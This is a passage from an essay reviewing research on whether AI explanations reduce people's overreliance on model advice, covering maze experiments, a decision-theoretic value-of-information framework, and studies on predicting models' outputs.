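| 1 | The same, hard mazes | 1.74 (0.89 to 2.76) |
| 2 | Written path against highlighted path, medium mazes | 1.63 (0.56 to 2.78) |
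| 2 | The same, hard mazes | 1.63 (0.69 to 2.57) |
| 4 | Bonus of 1 cent against 50 cents, hard mazes | 0.93 (0.41 to 1.46) |
| 4 | Answer only against highlighted path, hard mazes | 2.47 (1.72 to 3.36) |

#### Harder mazes

When people saw only the model's answer, they accepted far more wrong answers in medium mazes than in easy ones. The researchers had predicted that the highlighted path would reduce overreliance in both medium and hard mazes, but it clearly did so only in the hard ones. They suggest that the medium mazes weren't hard enough.

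The result for medium mazes is uncertain rather than negative, because the estimate was in the predicted direction and its interval only just includes zero. The result for easy mazes is even less clear. Vasconcelos and colleagues predicted no difference there and count the prediction as confirmed, but the interval is wide enough to include an effect larger than the one they found in the hard mazes. They also analysed the hard mazes separately, without testing whether the path helped more there than in the others. The study shows that a highlighted path can reduce overreliance in a hard maze, but it is weaker evidence that the path helped because the maze was hard.

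In a further, unplanned analysis, the path also made people more accurate in hard mazes than the answer alone did. Fok and Weld base their claim that checkable explanations produce complementary performance partly on this result. But no group did the test mazes without the model, so the comparison with people working alone depends on the pilot studies.

#### Written paths

In the second study, people saw the path as a list of directions beside the maze, such as "left, up, right, up". To check it, they had to read each step and trace it on the maze. They accepted more wrong answers than people who saw highlighted paths in medium and hard mazes. In an unplanned analysis, written paths were no better than no explanation.

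This is the most useful comparison in the five studies, because the written and highlighted paths show the same route through the same maze and differ mainly in how much work it takes to check them. But the researchers didn't assign people to the two kinds of path at random. They recruited 170 new people for the written paths and compared them with people from the first study who had seen highlighted ones, so some of the difference could come from who took part.

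#### Paths that make the error obvious

The third study tried to make wrong answers as easy to spot as possible, again in hard mazes. When the highlighted path reached a wall, it either stopped or continued beyond the wall in blue, depending on the version. The 15 people who saw the blue version accepted no wrong answers. The 16 who saw the path stop accepted fewer than people who saw only the answer, by 3.34 (1.31 to 5.36) on the same scale. They also seemed to accept fewer than people who saw an ordinary highlighted path, but that difference was uncertain.

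These groups were small, and the blue path left participants much less to check. A system that can colour the path correctly can detect when the path crosses a wall, so it could withhold the answer instead. Participants could also learn during practice that blue meant "wrong", without looking at the walls. The result shows that people reject answers when they know them to be wrong, and that overreliance has no natural minimum above zero, but it is weaker evidence of how well people check for themselves.

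#### Higher pay

If people weigh effort against reward, a larger reward should make them more careful. In the fourth study, 114 participants each did some hard mazes for a bonus of one cent per right answer and others for 50 cents. They accepted fewer wrong answers when the bonus was larger. If the reported effect is read as a change in log-odds, someone who would accept half of the wrong answers for one cent would accept about 28% of them for 50 cents.

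Half of these participants saw highlighted paths and half saw only the model's answers, so the study also repeated the first study's test with new people. Highlighting the path had a larger estimated effect than increasing the bonus fiftyfold. The comparison is rough, because an even larger bonus might have had a larger effect, but it suggests that making an answer easy to check can help people catch errors more than giving them a strong reason to be careful.

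#### What people would pay for a path

The fifth study measured how much people valued the path by adapting a method called cognitive effort discounting. Participants chose between doing a maze with only the model's answer for 100 credits and doing one with the path as well for fewer credits, starting at 50. The offer for the maze with the path rose each time they turned it down and fell each time they accepted it. After five choices, the gap between the final offer and 100 credits showed how much they would give up to have the path.

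The 76 participants were in two groups. One group valued highlighted paths 17 credits more in medium mazes than in easy ones (5 to 29). The other valued highlighted paths 19 credits more than written ones (10 to 28). However, 100 credits in medium mazes were worth only ten cents.

Someone who planned to accept the model's answer blindly would have no reason to give up credits for a path, since accepting the answer takes no effort with or without one. The choices therefore suggest that many people meant to use the path. They don't show that people used it to catch errors, because people may also have valued it as reassurance.

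#### How many people took part

Vasconcelos and colleagues report a total of 731 participants, but the samples in their five studies (340, 340, 286, 114 and 76) add up to 1,156 because some people were counted in more than one study. The second study included 170 new people and 170 from the first, and the third included 31 new people and 255 from the first two. Counting each person once gives 340 + 170 + 31 + 114 + 76 = 731.

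The first three studies are therefore not independent tests. If the 85 people who saw highlighted paths in hard mazes happened to be unusually careful, all three studies would overstate the benefit of highlighted paths. This is less worrying because the fourth study found the same benefit with new participants.

### Is engagement a rival cause or a step?

The highlighted and written paths seem to show that the effort of checking matters more than engagement. But a supporter of the engagement account could reply that the written path was so tedious that people stopped paying attention, and that an easy check works because it gets people to engage. This reply is compatible with Fok and Weld's argument, which also requires that someone follow the path.

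The two accounts conflict only if thinking harder helps people judge the model's answers even when the explanation gives them no practical way to check. An experiment could test this by varying forcing and the ease of checking separately. The accounts predict different results:

| Design | If thinking harder is enough | If thinking works through a check |
|---|---|---|
| Forcing, with no easy check | People reject more wrong answers and still accept right ones | People reject more answers of both kinds |
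| Easy check, with no forcing | Little change | People reject more wrong answers and still accept right ones |
| Forcing and an easy check | Little better than forcing alone | Much better than forcing alone |

The highlighted paths belong in the second row. They twice reduced overreliance in hard mazes without forcing people to think harder, which is good evidence that explanations can help without such forcing. The meal experiment comes closest to the first row. Forcing people to think harder reduced overreliance there, but they also seemed to do somewhat worse when the model was right.

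The pay study could have provided part of the comparison in the third row, since a higher bonus encourages effort without making the answer easier to check. If effort helps by getting people to check the answer, the higher bonus should have helped most when people could see the path. But Vasconcelos and colleagues analysed pay and paths separately and did not test whether the bonus helped more when the path was shown.

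*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* comes close to testing the two accounts against each other. It used partial explanations, which were meant to make people think by leaving them something to work out. In one study, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in another, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. In both, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions with a partial explanation than with none, and fewer still with a full one. If thinking harder were the main cause of success, partial explanations should probably have worked better than full ones.

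The evidence on need for cognition, or how much people enjoy thinking, is mixed. An easy check should be most useful to people who dislike effort. In an unplanned analysis of the medium mazes, the highlighted path did make less difference to people who enjoy thinking. But Vasconcelos and colleagues didn't find this pattern in the hard mazes, and *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* found that people with a high need for cognition benefited more from explanations.

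Researchers could also hold time constant by making everyone study either a highlighted or a written path for a full minute before answering. If the two groups caught equally many errors, the written path must have failed because people weren't willing to follow it. If the highlighted path still did better, it must also make checking more accurate, perhaps because people easily lose their place in a long list of directions.

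The evidence so far suggests that thinking harder is more a step in checking the answer than a separate reason people catch errors. People have to pay attention, and a larger reward or a forced pause can get them to do so. But extra attention is most useful when it lets them find out whether the answer is right.

### Warnings and hints with advice from a language model

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) tried three ways of changing how people use advice from a language model in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* Their 400 participants answered two difficult logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars from photographs. They answered each question alone, saw advice from GPT-4o that could be right or wrong, and then answered again. One group saw ordinary advice. The others saw one of three modified versions:

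- A disclaimer urged them to verify the answer.
- Highlights marked the words that the model was least certain about.
- The advice gave guidance without stating the answer, so that they had to work it out.

The changes reduced overreliance, but they generally reduced useful reliance too. Indirect advice made people better at sticking with their own judgement when they should, but they took significantly longer. Highlighting uncertain words had the least effect on reliance. In some cases, people also became more confident after wrongly relying on the AI or on themselves, when a good check would have made them less confident.

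This is roughly what one would expect if doubt and effort are not enough without a way to check the answer. Everyone, including the comparison group, had to answer first, which is itself a kind of forcing, so the experiment measures what the other changes add to it.

The one exception was that the disclaimer helped people rely on the model more appropriately in the logic questions, though not in the bean-jar questions. A logic question contains everything a reader needs to check the answer, while many of the beans in a jar are hidden. A reminder to verify an answer may work only where people can verify it. But this was one favourable result among several comparisons, with only two questions of each kind, so it needs replicating before anyone relies on it heavily.

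### How far the mazes generalise

Vasconcelos and colleagues chose mazes because they could control them, and several of the features they controlled make checking easier than usual. The path shown with each answer crossed a wall whenever the answer was wrong and never when it was right. People could therefore use the path to confirm a right answer as well as to reject a wrong one, which few real explanations allow.

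The errors in the mazes were also unambiguous once found, because anyone can see whether a line crosses a wall. By contrast, the passages that misled people in the experiment by González and colleagues were on the right subject but didn't support the answer. A person can follow such an explanation carefully and still accept a wrong answer.

The researchers first tried a more ordinary task, in which people answered questions about Wikipedia text and the model highlighted its answer. The easy version had one paragraph and the hard version had five. They stopped early, with far fewer participants than planned, after two studies showed no sign of a large effect. They think even the hard version was too easy, and many participants said they had just skimmed or searched the text. The cost-benefit account can explain this, since a highlight saves little work if people can find the answer in seconds.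 But that explanation came after the results, and the researchers found the effect with mazes only after looking for a task better suited to showing it.

In pilot studies, results also shifted when the researchers made small changes, such as adding a progress bar, naming the model, telling people whether they were right or stating the model's accuracy. Some participants enjoyed the mazes, which may have made them more willing to check than someone who reviews loan applications all day.

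At work, people may have much more reason to check an answer than they do in an experiment, but checking may also be much harder. A wrong diagnosis matters far more than a lost 50-cent bonus, which should make a doctor more careful, but she may have only a few minutes for each patient. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians said they had no time for feature-based explanations of individual predictions and asked instead for evidence that the tool had been clinically validated.

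## Does success come from the information an explanation carries?

Those clinicians wanted information they didn't already have. A doctor could use a clinical trial of the tool to judge how far to trust it, but a highlighted blood-pressure reading only repeats what is already on the patient's chart. According to the third account of why some explanations help, an explanation's value depends on what it adds to a person's knowledge.

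*Explanations are a Means to an End*, by Ziyang Guo, Berk Ustun and Jessica Hullman (2025, revised 2026), develops the idea with statistical decision theory, the mathematics of making good decisions under uncertainty. They criticize researchers for designing explanations to look plausible or to match the model, often without saying which decision the explanations should improve.

### What a signal is worth

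A decision task consists of the possible states of the world *s*, the actions *a* that a person can take, a score *u*(*a*, *s*) for each action in each state, and the joint probabilities of the states and the things the person can see. Guo, Ustun and Hullman call anything the person can see a signal, including the input, the model's answer and the explanation.

Their benchmark is an ideal reasoner who knows all these probabilities. When she sees a signal, she updates her beliefs correctly and picks the action with the highest expected score. Averaged over all the values *v* that a signal *V* can take, her score is

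*R*(*V*) = E<sub>*v*</sub>[max<sub>*a*</sub> E(*u*(*a*, *s*) | *V* = *v*)].

Without a signal, she can only choose the action that does best on average, whose expected score is *R*(∅) = max<sub>*a*</sub> E[*u*(*a*, *s*)]. The value of information is *R*(*V*) − *R*(∅). The benchmark *R*(*V*) is the highest score that anyone who sees only *V* can expect.

Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 answers right, and a person scores one point for accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one. Without other information, she does best by accepting every answer, so her average score, *R*(∅), is 0.80. Now suppose a warning appears next to 10 of the 20 wrong answers and none of the right ones. If she rejects those 10 and accepts the rest, her average score rises to 0.90, so the warning is worth 0.10.

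If the warning also appears next to 20 right answers, a flagged answer is wrong one time in three and an unflagged answer one time in seven. The warning therefore carries some information, but it doesn't improve her decisions, because a flagged answer is still probably right and she should accept it.

The same clue becomes valuable if the penalty for accepting a wrong answer is larger. Suppose she gains one point for accepting a right answer, loses three for accepting a wrong one, and gets nothing for rejecting. Over 100 answers, accepting everything earns 80 − 60 = 20 points. Rejecting the flagged answers earns 60 − 30 = 30, so the clue is worth 0.10 points per answer. Information has value only if it can change a decision, and whether it can depends on the points gained or lost.

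*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines the value of information in much the same way, and notes that people may misinterpret a model's recommendation or give it too much or too little weight. It also points out that when a person works with an AI assistant, the joint value of the model's signal and her own is what matters. A more accurate model is no more useful to her if it improves only on questions she would have got right anyway.

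### What people could gain, what they lack and what they do gain

Guo, Ustun and Hullman distinguish three quantities. In the table, *X* is the input and *A* stands for the decisions people make without the explanation. *B* and *B*₀ are people's average scores with and without the explanation.

| Value | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretic | *R*(*X*) − *R*(∅) | Everything an ideal reasoner could get from the input |
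| Human-complementary | *R*(*X*) − *R*(*A*) | The part that people's own decisions don't yet reflect |
| Behavioural | *B* − *B*₀ | The change in how well people actually do |

*R*(*A*) is the score of an ideal reasoner who sees people's decisions but not the input. The reasoning is that people's decisions will vary with any information they use, so an ideal reasoner can recover that information from the decisions.

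The first two formulas measure how much room for improvement the task offers, which is the same whatever explanation the model gives. Guo, Ustun and Hullman therefore split each quantity into the part that the explanation *Z* carries by itself and the remainder, which is the most that *Z* could help people extract from the input. For the human-complementary value, the two parts are *R*(*A*, *Z*) − *R*(*A*) and *R*(*X*) − *R*(*A*, *Z*).

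The first warning marks 10 wrong answers and no right ones. Suppose the person rejects 10 of the 20 wrong answers unaided and accepts everything else, so *R*(*A*) is 0.90. If the warning marks the same 10, it adds nothing. If it marks the other 10, an ideal reasoner with both signals would score 1.00, so the warning adds 0.10. The behavioural value could still be zero if she ignores the warning, or negative if it makes her doubt right answers too.

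In a medical demonstration, the three researchers estimated how much chest scans could contribute to deciding whether to do a biopsy. The scans contained information worth about 0.12 beyond what the radiologists' reports reflected, but the explanations by themselves carried little of it.

### Why an ideal reasoner never needs an explanation

Their main theoretical result, Proposition 1, concerns explanations that a program computes from the input and the model's answer *Ŷ*. Such an explanation adds nothing for an ideal reasoner who already has both:

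*R*(*X*, *Ŷ*, *Z*) = *R*(*X*, *Ŷ*).

The proof takes three steps.

1. The program follows a fixed procedure, so anyone who knows the procedure, the input and the answer can produce the explanation herself.
2. The ideal reasoner knows how all the signals occur together, which includes knowing this procedure. Seeing the explanation leaves her beliefs unchanged: *p*(*s* | *x*, *ŷ*, *z*) = *p*(*s* | *x*, *ŷ*).
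3. With the same beliefs she chooses the same action in every case, so her average score is the same.

The paper derives this from a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell. If one signal can be generated from another without knowing the truth, it can't be more useful than the original. The theorem also covers explanations that are partly random, such as LIME's, which depend on the words it happens to remove, as long as the randomness is independent of the truth.

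By the same argument, the model's answer is useless to an ideal reasoner who has the model's input, because that reasoner has already drawn every correct conclusion from it. Proposition 1 therefore counts against explanations no more than it counts against any other AI advice.

The drawing of a maze includes every wall, so the ideal reasoner knows the way out as soon as she sees it and learns nothing from a highlighted path. Yet with hard mazes, people accepted far fewer wrong answers when they saw a path. The benefit must come from something that the ideal reasoner has and people lack. People know that a path can't cross a wall, but they lack time and attention. The path saves them the search and shows them where to look.

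People may also lack knowledge on less familiar tasks. Someone who has never seen a lorikeet can learn from three photographs of lorikeets that a bee-eater is a different bird. An ideal reasoner would already know this, so this benefit is also zero under the formula.

An appendix to the paper describes three kinds of imperfect reasoner:

- A misinformed reasoner takes in only a blurred version of the input. An explanation can help if she finds its connection with the truth easier to use than the input's.
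- A misoptimising reasoner has the right beliefs but doesn't always choose the best action, perhaps because she is short of time. An explanation can help her estimate how likely the model's answer is to be right, and she can then give it that much weight.
- An uninformed reasoner knows nothing about how the input or the model's answers relate to the truth. She has no grounds for judging either the answer or the explanation, so it would have to state the probability that the answer is right.

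These are sketches, not findings about people. But the uninformed reasoner is in the same position as the person Fok and Weld describe who doesn't know what counts as a legal path, and the misoptimising reasoner does something very similar to checking.

### When an explanation brings in something new

Proposition 1 doesn't apply when the explanation draws on information outside the input and the answer, such as the Wikipedia sentences in the experiment by González and colleagues. Listeners couldn't have worked out those sentences from the question.

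The proposition can also fail to apply when the model has information the person lacks. For example, a lender's model may use payment records that don't appear on the loan officer's screen. She then learns something new from an explanation that includes two missed payments, even though the program computed the explanation entirely from the model's input.

Sometimes people know something that isn't in the model's input. Guo, Ustun and Hullman suggest testing for this by giving an ideal reasoner that input, then adding people's decisions to see whether the reasoner's score rises. If it does, the ceiling has to be higher to account for what people know.

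Questions of fact raise a harder problem for the theory. Someone who knew the correct answer to every question would already know that Einstein was born in Ulm, so even a retrieved document would be worthless to her. The document has value only if we assume a reasoner who knows how often the model is right but doesn't know the facts. The theory suits repeated decisions under uncertainty, such as approving loans, better than it suits looking things up.

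A sentence from a trusted source gives people new information and also lets them check the answer. The success of the Wikipedia sentences therefore supports the information account and Fok and Weld's account equally well.

### Fake hotel reviews and honest product reviews

Guo, Ustun and Hullman tested their framework on data from two earlier studies. *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2019) asked crowd workers to tell genuine hotel reviews from fakes written by other crowd workers. A simple model classified 87% of the 320 reviews correctly. Each group of 80 workers saw a different version of the task, and each worker judged 20 reviews. The other study, by Bansal and colleagues, used book and beer reviews.

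It is hard to interpret a gain without knowing what the comparison group saw. Lai and Tan had one group that got no help and another that saw the model's label without an explanation. The gains in the re-analysis match a comparison with the group that saw only the label.

| What people saw | Accuracy | Gain over the label alone (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| The review only | 51.1% | – |
| The model's label | 61.9% | – |
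| The label and two similar reviews, one genuine and one fake | 69.7% | 0.08 (0.04 to 0.11) |
| The label and a heatmap of the model's ten most influential words | 72.5% | 0.10 (0.07 to 0.13) |
| The label and a heatmap of random words | about 69% | 0.07 (0.03 to 0.10) |
| The label and a statement that the model is about 87% accurate | 74.6% | – |

The figure of 69% is the accuracy with the label alone plus the gain from the re-analysis.

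On the product reviews, none of the four kinds of highlight made much difference. The eight estimated effects, four for books and four for beers, ranged from −0.02 to 0.01. Only one was clearly different from zero: on beer reviews, highlights that supported both possible answers had a negative effect.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman attribute the contrast to what people already knew. Without explanations, people's decisions about the hotel reviews reflected only about a fifth of the available information. On their own, the real heatmaps and the similar reviews carried between 26% and 39% of what people lacked. On the book reviews, highlights for the recommended answer carried about half of all the available information but almost none of what people lacked, since most people can tell whether a reviewer liked a book. The researchers say that if they had applied their framework before the experiment,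 it would have predicted that explanations wouldn't help.

That prediction is an advantage of the approach because a designer could ask a few dozen people to do the task unaided, compare their decisions with the proposed explanations, and drop any explanation that only repeats what people already notice. But the hotel review results are weaker evidence that information caused the gains.

The first problem with crediting the information is that a random heatmap produced about two thirds of the gain from the real one, even though its highlighted words reveal nothing about the review that isn't in the text. Lai and Tan found that both heatmaps made people follow the model more often, with people accepting its label on 73.4% of reviews with random highlights and 78.7% with real ones. They take the difference to mean that people got something useful from the real highlights beyond a placebo effect.

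The heatmap mostly gave people a reason to defer to the model, which was 87% accurate. People shown the real heatmap followed the model on 78.7% of reviews and were right 72.5% of the time. Someone who followed it on a random 78.7% of reviews and contradicted it on the rest would be right 0.787 × 87% + 0.213 × 13% = 71.2% of the time, with no ability to spot its mistakes. These figures imply that people with the heatmap accepted about 79% of the model's right labels and 74% of its wrong ones, a difference that Lai and Tan did not find statistically significant. People with the heatmap also scored far below the 87% that the model achieved alone.

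The second problem is that the two studies had different comparison groups. The comparison group saw only the model's label on the hotel reviews, but on the product reviews it also saw the model's confidence in each answer, which was hard to improve on. When Lai and Tan told people that the model was about 87% accurate, without explaining any of its labels, those people did better than people with heatmaps. If they had been the comparison group, the heatmaps would have shown a loss of about two points instead of a gain.

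People can defer more to a model even when what they are told about it is false. In another experiment, Lai and Tan told some workers that the same model was only about 50% accurate, no better than chance. These workers were still significantly more accurate than those who saw the model's label with no statement about its accuracy. Adding that the model was correct "5 out of 10 times" removed the advantage. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that people improve by using information well.

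The benchmarks are also somewhat uncertain. Every review is different, so a reasoner with a record of each one could look up the answer. To prevent this, Guo, Ustun and Hullman grouped similar reviews and explanations into clusters and let the ideal reasoner see only which cluster a case belonged to. They warn in an appendix that people who see the original material may then outperform the ideal reasoner, whose score is meant to be the upper limit. The workers in both studies had read the full reviews, so the percentages of available information are best treated as rough estimates.

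### Information that people leave unused

The framework may be more useful for finding out what people miss. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, measure this as *R*(*D*, *V*) − *R*(*D*), where *D* is the decisions someone has made and *V* is a signal she could have used. The result is small if the signal is irrelevant or if she has already taken it into account. The same measure can also identify information in a person's decisions that is missing from a model's. On chest scans, for example, radiologists' reports and each of five image models contained information that the other lacked.

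They also analysed the judgements of 5,524 people who had tried to recognise deepfakes, which are AI-manipulated videos. People's unaided judgements captured about 15% of the available information, and the model's predictions captured about 65%. When people saw the predictions and could revise their judgements, they captured only about 30%, much less than if they had copied the model.

*Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2024), an earlier analysis of the same data, compared seven features of the videos. A flickering face was the feature that the model used best and unaided people used worst. People still made too little use of it after they saw the model's prediction.

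This suggests an explanation that would satisfy both accounts. If the model pointed to the second when a face flickers, it would show people the information they were missing, and they could confirm it by watching the clip. A flicker doesn't prove that a video is fake, but checking for one takes much less effort than studying the whole video. Neither paper tested such an explanation.

Guo and colleagues tested ILIV-SHAP, a variant of the attribution method SHAP. It gives each feature a share of the information that the model's prediction adds to people's own judgement, rather than a share of the prediction itself. 421 people each estimated the prices of 12 houses, first alone and then with a model's prediction. They saw six features of each house. The researchers disguised two of these, the year of remodelling and the quality of materials, as "Feature X" and "Feature Y" with rescaled values,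 so that people couldn't interpret them.

One model used all six features, and the other used only the four that people could understand. The researchers added noise to the first model to make the two about equally accurate. In the table, improvement means how much people's average percentage error fell after they saw the first model's prediction.

| What people saw with the first model's prediction | Improvement in percentage points (95% interval) |
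|---|---|
| No explanation | 5.96 (5.50 to 6.42) |
| SHAP values | 5.88 (5.47 to 6.28) |
| SHAP values, with highlights on features that added information people lacked | 6.94 (6.50 to 7.38) |

Ordinary SHAP values made no difference, as in many other experiments. The highlights added about one percentage point and helped only with the model that had information people lacked. With the other model, people who saw the highlights improved by 5.31 points, compared with an average of 5.96 across all three displays.

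This case bears on Fok and Weld's argument because nobody could have used the highlights to check a price. A person who reads that "Feature Y" lowers the prediction by $6,200 doesn't know what the feature is, let alone whether the amount is reasonable. The highlights gave her a reason to think that the model was using information she didn't have, and so to move her estimate towards its prediction.

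The experiment isn't a clear counterexample, though. Guo and colleagues measured improvement over people's first guesses, and people could have improved by deferring more to the model, as they apparently did with the hotel reviews. We also can't tell from the figures whether people who saw highlights beat the model. Guo and colleagues describe the experiment as a proof of concept, since they had built the missing information into it themselves.

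### Does a check have to reveal the truth?

Guo, Ustun and Hullman object to Fok and Weld's view. They argue that verifiability is linked to usefulness "only insofar as the explanation directly reveals state", where "state" means the true answer. They say Fok and Weld overlook how explanations, answers and inputs are related. An explanation that reveals little by itself may still help a person make better use of what she knows. For example, a summary of the model's overall accuracy is the same for every case, so it can't show which answers are wrong. But if the accuracy is low, the summary can lead someone with inside knowledge to rely on that knowledge instead of the model.

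Fok and Weld sometimes write as though a checkable explanation has to settle the matter alone. They say that a passage quoted from a trusted source allows verification "even in isolation", and they contrast Einstein's birthplace with the film review by asking whether the highlighted text is enough by itself. If they meant this by verifiability, the objection would succeed, and their own favourite example, the maze, would refute them, because a path drawn on a blank sheet of paper doesn't show whether it crosses a wall.

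The best reply is that the person has the maze in front of her, so the path only has to make it easy to compare the answer with the maze. It doesn't have to contain the truth itself. Guo and colleagues illustrate how two signals can depend on each other in this way with an example where two people each toss a fair coin and the question is whether the coins match. Seeing one coin doesn't help unless you also see the other. Similarly, someone with only ten seconds needs both the walls and the path to check the answer. An ideal reasoner needs only the walls, which is why the formula assigns the path no value.

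The reply also exposes a gap in the framework. A path without walls carries no information, so the framework assigns all the value of the maze to the remainder, the part that the explanation might help people extract. It would do the same for a scribble or a blank page, although only the path helps anyone. Guo, Ustun and Hullman suggest using the calculation to test when verifiability goes with effectiveness, but that test would also need a separate measure of verifiability, such as the time a check takes.

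So the two sides barely disagree about mazes. The misoptimising reasoner uses an explanation to estimate whether the model is right and then weighs the model's answer accordingly, a description that would fit in Fok and Weld's paper.

They do disagree about whether an explanation can help *only* by allowing a check, and on this point the information account has the better case. Confidence scores helped both González's listeners and the people who judged reviews for Bansal and colleagues, even though nobody can check a bare number against a question or a review. Fok and Weld treat confidence scores as a baseline rather than as explanations, so by definition these results don't count against their claim. But if a number can help people decide when to overrule a model, an explanation they can't check presumably could too. The evidence better supports a weaker claim, that explanations seldom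 improve on a confidence score unless they make the answer easier to check.

Information alone can't explain success either. Highlighted and written paths carry the same information about a maze, but people caught more errors with the highlighted ones. How much an explanation could help a person depends on the information she lacks, but how much it does help seems to depend heavily on how much work it takes to use.

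## Does success come from being able to predict the model?

The last of the four accounts holds that good explanations teach people which cases a model gets wrong. Photographers have this kind of knowledge about their cameras. They know from experience that automatic exposure gets some scenes wrong, such as snow, so they can override it without an explanation of each exposure.

In 2017, Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim described two ways of testing simulatability, or how well an explanation helps people predict a model's output. In forward simulation, a person sees a new input, such as a film review, and predicts whether the model will label it positive. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees a review and the model's label for it, then predicts what the label would be if a few words were different.

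### From predicting an answer to knowing it is wrong

People who use a model to make a decision can usually see its answer, so they need to judge whether it is right rather than predict it. Chacha Chen and colleagues argued that judging this also takes some knowledge of the correct answers.

A model can be perfectly predictable and its errors still no easier to spot. People can predict the model's output for the 100 defendants with identical files, but they can't tell which 30 it is wrong about. Conversely, a person may have no idea which maze exit a neural network will output, or why, and still be able to check its answer by following the path.

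A defender of the account could reply that it concerns the model's general habits, not single outputs. Someone who knows that a model adds $350,000 to the price of an apartment for every bathroom can work out that it will overprice a tiny apartment with three bathrooms. The reply is fair, but it adds the premise that she knows a third bathroom isn't worth $350,000 there and thinks of this when such an apartment comes up. So there are two things to test: whether explanations make models predictable, and whether people who can predict a model catch more of its errors.

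### Do explanations make models predictable?

The first test is easy to get wrong, because a person can predict a fairly accurate model while ignoring it completely. If the model is right 80% of the time, someone who simply gives the right answers will match 80% of its outputs. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, closed off this shortcut by choosing cases so that the model was right on half of them and wrong on the other half. (This is Mohit Bansal, not the Bansal of the beer-review experiment.)

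The participants were 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. Some predicted how a model would label excerpts from film reviews, and others whether it would put a person's income above $50,000. In the forward test, they studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and then predicted its outputs for new cases. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted the outputs for the same new cases again. In the counterfactual test, they predicted the model's outputs for altered cases, first without explanations and then with them.

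Hase and Bansal tested five kinds of explanation, including LIME's word weights and rules called anchors. Before seeing any explanations, students correctly predicted about 63% of outputs for reviews and 71% for incomes. LIME raised accuracy by 11 points for incomes but only one point for reviews. Explanations that showed a similar case from the training data raised accuracy by 9.5 points in the counterfactual test and lowered it slightly in the forward test. No other gain was clearly different from zero.

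Even these two successes are uncertain. Hase and Bansal made 20 overlapping comparisons, and about one in 20 would look significant by chance at the usual threshold. No group looked at the examples a second time without explanations, so seeing the examples again could also have contributed to the gains. But most of the intervals extended about ten points in each direction, so the experiment could easily have missed real benefits.

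One of their failures shows why an accurate explanation may not help with prediction. The model labelled "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and the anchor gave "bittersweet" as the reason. The altered version began "A teary film", and the model labelled it negative. The anchor's rule covered only texts that contain "bittersweet", so it gave no basis for predicting the new label.

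*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) gave people a much better chance to learn. In the study, 173 crowd workers guessed whether a model would label each hotel review genuine or fake. They then edited the review to make the model less confident in its answer, watching its output change as they typed. They made 7.5 edits per review on average, so each person saw the model's response to roughly 225 texts. Explanations appeared during the 20 practice reviews but not during the 10 test reviews.

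The table gives the results for BERT, a neural network that classified about 90% of reviews correctly. Two groups saw highlights from standard attribution methods. Two other groups saw highlights from a simple linear model that the researchers had trained to imitate BERT, and one of these groups also saw a list of the 40 words that most strongly pushed the linear model towards "genuine" or "fake".

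| Explanation during practice | Model's answers guessed correctly | Test answers reversed by editing | Fall in the model's confidence in the test (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 12.4% | 9.2 |
| LIME highlights | 56.4% | 7.7% | 6.1 |
| Integrated-gradients highlights | 56.6% | 13.6% | 10.4 |
| Highlights from the imitation | 60.5% | 21.3% | 14.9 |
| The same, with the word list | 55.7% | 31.6% | 23.6 |

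No explanation made people significantly better at guessing the model's answer, but those who had seen the word list reversed far more of the model's answers than those who had seen no explanation. Arora and colleagues suggest that people can learn a few links between words and outputs without knowing how the model combines them. A person may learn that "family" makes the model more likely to call a review fake but still be unable to add up the effects of a hundred other words.

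Knowing how to reverse a model's answer might help people catch errors more than knowing how to predict it. The experiment's rules allowed harmless rewording, such as replacing "My husband and I" with "We". This doesn't change whether the writer stayed at the hotel, so if it changes the model's answer from "fake" to "genuine", one of the two answers must be wrong. The person still doesn't know which, but she has learned that the answer depends on a trivial detail. Arora and colleagues did not test whether people could use such reversals to judge reviews better.

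### Predictable prices and unnoticed mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) is the most direct test of the account. It measured both how well people predicted a model and how well they corrected its large errors. In four experiments, 3,800 crowd workers estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment and the same predicted prices. The model used either two of the facts or all eight, and its formula was either visible or hidden. The two-fact formula added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot.

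In the first experiment, people who saw the short formula were best at predicting the model's output, as expected, but they didn't use the model any better. On ordinary apartments, their estimates were just as far from the model's price as those of people who saw the eight-fact model with its formula hidden, and everyone would have done better on average by copying the model.

The researchers then showed everyone an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model badly overpriced. People who could see a formula stayed closer to the inflated price than people who couldn't. The second experiment, with all prices cut to a tenth, gave the same result.

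Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, people had to predict the model's output before giving their own estimate. Those who couldn't see the formula wrongly assumed that the model would account for the odd layout, so they predicted too low a figure, which may have lowered their own estimates. If so, misunderstanding the model helped them correct it. Second, a screen full of coefficients may have distracted people from the layout.

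Two further experiments support distraction as the explanation. When people estimated every price before seeing the model, the visible formula no longer did any harm. The harm returned when the researchers stopped asking people to predict the model's output, so the low predictions can't be the whole cause. It essentially disappeared again for people who saw a red message saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms.

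The experiments show that people can understand a model well enough to predict it and still miss a glaring mistake that follows directly from its formula. They don't show that being able to predict a model makes people worse at catching its errors, because the visible eight-fact formula was the hardest version to predict and people who saw it also corrected too little. The harm seems to come from displaying the formula. The red message gave no information about how the model worked, but it improved people's corrections because it pointed to the feature of the apartment that mattered.

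### Predicting the AI and deciding with it

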